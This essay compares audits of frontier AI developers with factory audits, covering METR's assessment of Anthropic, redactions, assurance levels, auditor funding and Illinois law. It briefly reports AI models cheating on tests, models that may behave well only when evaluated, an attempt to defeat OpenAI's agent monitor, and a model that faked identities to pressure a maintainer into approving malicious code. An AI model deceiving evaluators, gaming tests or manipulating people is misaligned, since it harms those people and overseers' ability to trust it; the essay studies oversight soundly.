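From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) estimates that the work took about two and a half full-time people, which comes to roughly 140 working days. Sedex's minimum for an audit of a factory with 600 workers is three working days. The team interviewed about 15 employees and read internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the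 data.

Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic could decline individual requests from METR, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself. METR did the equivalent of a factory audit with a long document review, some worker interviews and hardly any walk-through.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times the old rate. Readers can follow one part of the evidence, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams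 Building AI* that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 when models from other developers are included.

METR's access affected the result. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could argue that Anthropic had made one jump and then carried on at its old pace. The scores of unreleased models rule that out, which an outsider with an ordinary account could not have discovered.

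The interviews and surveys needed more caution. In informal polls on the company's chat system, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who can now set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for the training run, and the experiment may fail. Factory auditors worry that workers will hide problems, but here the danger was that employees overrated their tools. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it calls this figure substantially uncertain. It is more confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration.

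### What Anthropic redacted

Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details were confidential and could help competitors speed up. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. As a result, METR could report that it saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, but not the analysis supporting that conclusion.

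Anthropic's reason is plausible. A list of the methods that gave the largest gains would be valuable to a rival, and anyone who worries that AI is advancing too fast should hesitate to publish one. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, defended the redactions on these grounds but acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check. But a company could give the same reason for removing something embarrassing, and outsiders would not know the difference.

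METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on it. It also published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Factory auditors rarely get to disclose such limits. When a supervisor deleted most of Than T.'s findings about a factory in Myanmar, later readers had no sign that anything was missing. METR also disclosed that, halfway through, Anthropic had dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. Ali Enterprises reportedly kept auditors out of some areas too, but its certificate didn't show that.

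Outside assessments can be published without heavy redaction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It states that, apart from exceptions marked in the report, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. But a study of why research is speeding up is bound to involve more trade secrets than one of how a company supervises its agents.

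Developers also have to trust the auditor to protect what it learns. METR's *Updates* disclose two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models, and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but an organisation that holds several developers' secrets is an obvious target.

### The August risk report

METR's main finding was not very awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive had been warning since September that AI was increasingly building its successors. A second document, published the same day, is better evidence of METR's independence because it criticises Anthropic's account of the risk.

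In August, Anthropic told the public that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR had the private version of that report. Brinsa writes that Anthropic's central estimate there was a speedup just below two, which the company thought more likely to be too high than too low. Yet Anthropic added that the overall speedup might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

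Anthropic's public statement was accurate, since 1.97 is less than two, but it gave readers a poor idea of how close the estimate was to that limit. An auditor who checked only whether each statement was true would have passed it.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days after the review, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. Whether METR's criticism influenced that decision is unknown.

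The review appeared 16 weeks after the date of the models it covered. If Anthropic was moving at twice its old pace, it made as much progress in that time as it once made in more than seven months. A factory's fire exits change much more slowly, so an audit report on them stays useful for longer.

### Testing OpenAI's monitoring

OpenAI runs a system that monitors its internal AI agents for misbehaviour. In 2026, OpenAI let one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spend three weeks trying to defeat the system. They found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected systems in use, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR has not verified this. A factory's corrective action plan has the same weakness if nobody returns to check the repairs.

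An earlier assessment, METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, depended more on OpenAI's word. METR used an AI system to review the model's reasoning, and this caught many cases of cheating. It also gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist". METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) explains that the company's answers made METR more confident that the test results weren't misleading. A developer that answers falsely risks being contradicted later by employees. But a checklist is still closer to the deletion certificates that Facebook collected than to an inspection.

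After its first review of an Anthropic risk report in October 2025, METR acknowledged that its practices would not hold up against a developer that tried to game the review.

### Four levels of assurance

An outside "audit" of a developer could mean that the auditors read its answers to a questionnaire or that they searched its servers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to make clear how an audit was done. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor relies on the company's unverified claims.

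At level 1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular AI system. Brundage and colleagues considered this the best existing practice in January 2026 and recommended it as the minimum for frontier AI. At level 2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and examines risks across the whole company. They recommended this as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At level 3, the auditor makes even fewer assumptions, and at level 4, the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company.

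Brundage and colleagues judge that levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, either technically or organisationally. If only the highest level can rule out deception, then a clean report today means just that the auditor found no problem in what the company provided. Factory auditors were in much the same position when a factory kept a second ledger that they were not shown.

METR's work at Anthropic probably went beyond level 1, since it concerned the whole research operation and used a lot of private data. It did not reach the upper levels, because Anthropic supplied the data and could refuse requests.

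Brundage and colleagues also want audit reports to list the assumptions behind each conclusion, so that a conclusion lapses when one of its assumptions stops being true. For example, a company could not keep relying on a report after changing the safety filter that the auditor had tested. Auditors would periodically examine things that change slowly, such as management, look again after a major release or incident, and monitor fast-changing systems automatically.

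Some of the proposal's many authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR, so they have an interest in the field's growth. Ajeya Cotra, who also works at METR, is more sceptical about starting with audits. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, written in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) argues that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing". An auditor needs a standard, and there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. A good result on an alignment test may only mean that training taught the model to do well on such tests.

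Brundage and colleagues reply in effect that many safety details are legitimately secret and need expert interpretation, so publication can't replace an auditor. Each side has a point about a different kind of question. An auditor can confirm in private whether a company ran a test it promised to run, much as an engineer can confirm that a factory installed a sprinkler. To judge whether a model might evade control, experts first have to agree on what would count as evidence, and they can hardly do that if only two or three people have seen the data. METR's estimate of acceleration addresses a question of the second kind. It depends on judgment, METR's own team was not unanimous, and other researchers can't repeat the analysis.

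### Who could pay the auditors

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and companies to hire them on standard terms, so that a developer can't shop around for a favourable auditor. They also recommend a waiting period when someone moves between an auditor and a developer, in either direction. The METR assessment shows how such moves can create conflicts of interest. One team member had been discussing a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

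These rules help, but the auditor still depends on the company it audits. Brundage and colleagues therefore call for urgent work on alternatives to having the audited company pay its auditor. The table compares that arrangement with four others.

| Who pays | Who would choose the auditor | What could still bias the report |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, directly | The developer | Hope of being hired again |
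| Donors | The auditor and the developer, by agreement | Fear of losing access; the donors' own views |
| A pool that all developers pay into | An independent body, perhaps at random | Side payments, unless someone repeats some of the work |
| An insurer that covers the developer's risks | The insurer | Indifference to harms that the policy excludes |
| A government | A public agency | Political pressure |

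METR relies on donors. In August 2026, it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so no developer can ruin it by withholding a fee. But donors can change their minds, and they would have less reason to fund an assessor if no developer gave it access.

A pool would copy the Gujarat design, though random assignment would help less in AI audits. An auditor assigned among hundreds of plants might never see the same one again, but with five developers and perhaps as many qualified auditors, each auditor would soon return to a company it had already examined, and each company would know all the auditors. A pool would still stop a developer from rewarding leniency with more work, but the independent repeat tests would matter more than random assignment.

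Unlike brands' auditors, insurers would have their own money at stake. But an insurer can charge for a risk only if its policy covers it. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle quickly which AI risks insurers may exclude, and to require developers that sell to the state to carry explicit coverage. Insurance would probably work best for frequent, moderate losses such as data theft. An insurer has little reason to investigate the risk of a catastrophe whose claims it could never pay.

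### What the law requires

Illinois will be the first American state to require independent audits of large frontier developers. Starting on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later, a company must hire an outside party every year to audit its compliance with the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor must also assess the company's internal controls and have technical expertise in frontier model safety.

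The developer selects and pays the auditor. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that the fee must be their only financial tie and can't depend on the audit's result. This rules out a bonus for a clean report, but the auditor could still favor the developer in the hope of being hired again the next year. The auditor has a right to the materials it reasonably needs, a right METR did not have at Anthropic.

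The public will see much less than the auditor does. The developer has to publish a "high-level summary" of the report on its website within 30 days of receiving it, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. An accurate summary can still leave out the finding that matters, for example by reporting an estimate of 1.97 as "less than two". According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, developers who redact their published safety documents must keep the unredacted information for five years, which at least preserves evidence for anyone with the power to ask for it later.

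The audit's scope may be a larger problem. Latham & Watkins write that the auditor assesses whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law. Much of the law requires a developer to write, publish and follow its own safety framework, and a vague framework is easy to follow. Europe's audits of online platforms have a similar weakness, because the platform proposes the benchmarks for judging its own compliance.

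WTTW's *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* reports that in May 2026 John Curran, the Republican leader in the state senate, complained that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from doing the audits. Amendments then clarified who may carry out an audit, what it should include and how to protect proprietary information. TechNet, a technology industry group, still objected. Nobody yet knows which firms will qualify, or whether enough of them will exist by 2028.

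The other main laws ask for less outside checking:

- **California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act** require large developers to describe how they use third parties, but neither requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A developer can therefore comply by describing a modest assessment. New York's fines, which The Paypers reported in November 2026, reach $1 million for a first violation. The law applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so that is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue.
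- **The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI**, which companies choose whether to sign, asks for independent outside evaluators to test the models with the greatest risks. It makes exceptions for a model similar to one already shown to be safe, and for a company that has searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. These are tests of a model before and after release, rather than an annual audit of the company.

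Illinois also requires a reporting channel closer to the Fair Food Program's complaint line. Large developers must let employees report concerns anonymously, update them monthly on what is being done, and send directors and officers a quarterly summary. Employees can also use the state attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions. An engineer who knows that the company skipped a safety test can report it that day, whereas an auditor may arrive 11 months later and not request the records that would reveal it.

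### Payment, scarce clients and notice

Prediction 5 was that auditors chosen and paid by a developer will report fewer serious problems than auditors whom someone else assigns and pays, if nobody repeats their tests. Nobody can test this prediction yet. METR takes no fee, but Anthropic agreed to let it in, so it is neither a typical hired auditor nor an assigned one. The Illinois audits will allow a comparison if METR or a government institute examines the same developers in the same year, but only a rough one, because compliance auditors and researchers look for different things.

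There are so few frontier developers that an auditor has a strong reason not to offend any of them, and METR's experience shows that this pressure exists even without a fee. METR notes that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. It criticised them anyway, and it challenged Anthropic's August report, so the pressure does not always stop an auditor from speaking out. But METR has donors, a public reputation for candour and several other developers to work with, while a small firm with one large client would have none of these. Cases in which an assessor softened its report to keep its access are also hard to detect, because the assessor would be unlikely to mention it.

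Factory auditors who returned to a site recorded about 4% fewer violations. METR published eight assessments of Anthropic's models, reports or systems between October 2025 and November 2026 without obviously becoming more lenient. In May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from automated research was very low but called the evidence in Anthropic's February report inadequate. It found the employee survey too small and the questions too coarse, and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". By November, METR thought the company had plausibly crossed its own warning threshold.

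The repeat visits also let METR use private information from earlier reviews, which was a clear advantage. They involved some of the back-and-forth of a factory audit's closing meeting. For both the February sabotage report and the report on automated research, METR reviewed the original text and then Anthropic's revised version. But METR (2026) published both of its reviews and explained how they differed, so readers can see what changed during the discussion.

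Prediction 6 was that developers will do better on audits whose dates and tests they know in advance. All the assessments described here were arranged in advance, so there are no surprise visits to compare them with. The exercise at OpenAI does show that an expected test can find serious faults. Notice should matter least for faults of this kind, because a company can't rebuild its monitoring system in a week, just as a factory can't build an emergency exit in that time.

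Advance notice may matter less if auditors are always present. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving METR staff employee-level access to its internal systems, according to *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026). Akinai (2026), in a report for a Japanese news site, adds that six people got company hardware, desks and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic has no veto over publication of their risk analysis. Staging a good impression is much harder when an auditor comes in every day. But auditors who work alongside the people they are assessing may grow reluctant to embarrass them.

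The model may also detect the audit. OpenAI's latest models show more signs of recognising when someone is evaluating them, and a model that behaves well only during evaluations would mislead an auditor even if the company had no warning of the audit.

### Private auditors or government inspectors

Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, mainly because they doubt that governments alone have the expertise, staff and speed needed. Their doubt is reasonable, because government agencies have struggled even with far simpler technology. Gujarat's regulator barely read the pollution audits it received, and New York City's department overlooked most of the potential violations that the state's auditors later found. A private auditor can also pay engineers more than a government can and change its methods within weeks of a new model's release.

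The case for inspectors depends on their powers. Anthropic could refuse METR's requests, withdraw a planned check and decide what the public would read, and METR had no way to insist. An inspector with legal authority could demand files and punish a refusal. The European Commission can already evaluate general-purpose models itself or appoint independent experts to do it. In the United States, the journalist Kelsey Piper has called on Congress to subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz supports the idea. Legislators could then read the full evidence on acceleration without giving it to the company's rivals.

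Governments already test frontier models. Anthropic says that during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute says its investigations have found no evidence of real-world harm. The discovery was worthwhile, but the incident also shows that public inspectors can create risks of their own.

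A government may also be a poor judge of a company it is in a dispute with. If an inspector reported to the officials who designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, the inspector could use a safety audit to continue that dispute, or go easy on a developer that had accepted the Pentagon's terms. Private auditors have commercial reasons to be lenient, but they can't ban a company from government work.

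Brundage and colleagues propose a compromise modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American listed companies. Private firms would audit the developers, and a non-profit body would audit those firms. The government would approve the non-profit's standards, and the non-profit could withdraw a firm's accreditation.

That threat could change the auditor's incentives. In the earlier example, an honest report cost the auditor $400,000 on average in lost work. Suppose the auditor has four such contracts, together worth $8 million over five years, and would lose them all if the oversight body caught it being lenient. Leniency would then lose the auditor money on average if the chance of being caught exceeded 5%. The body could probably reach that detection rate by repeating a modest share of the tests, provided that developers had to give it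 the same access as the first auditor.
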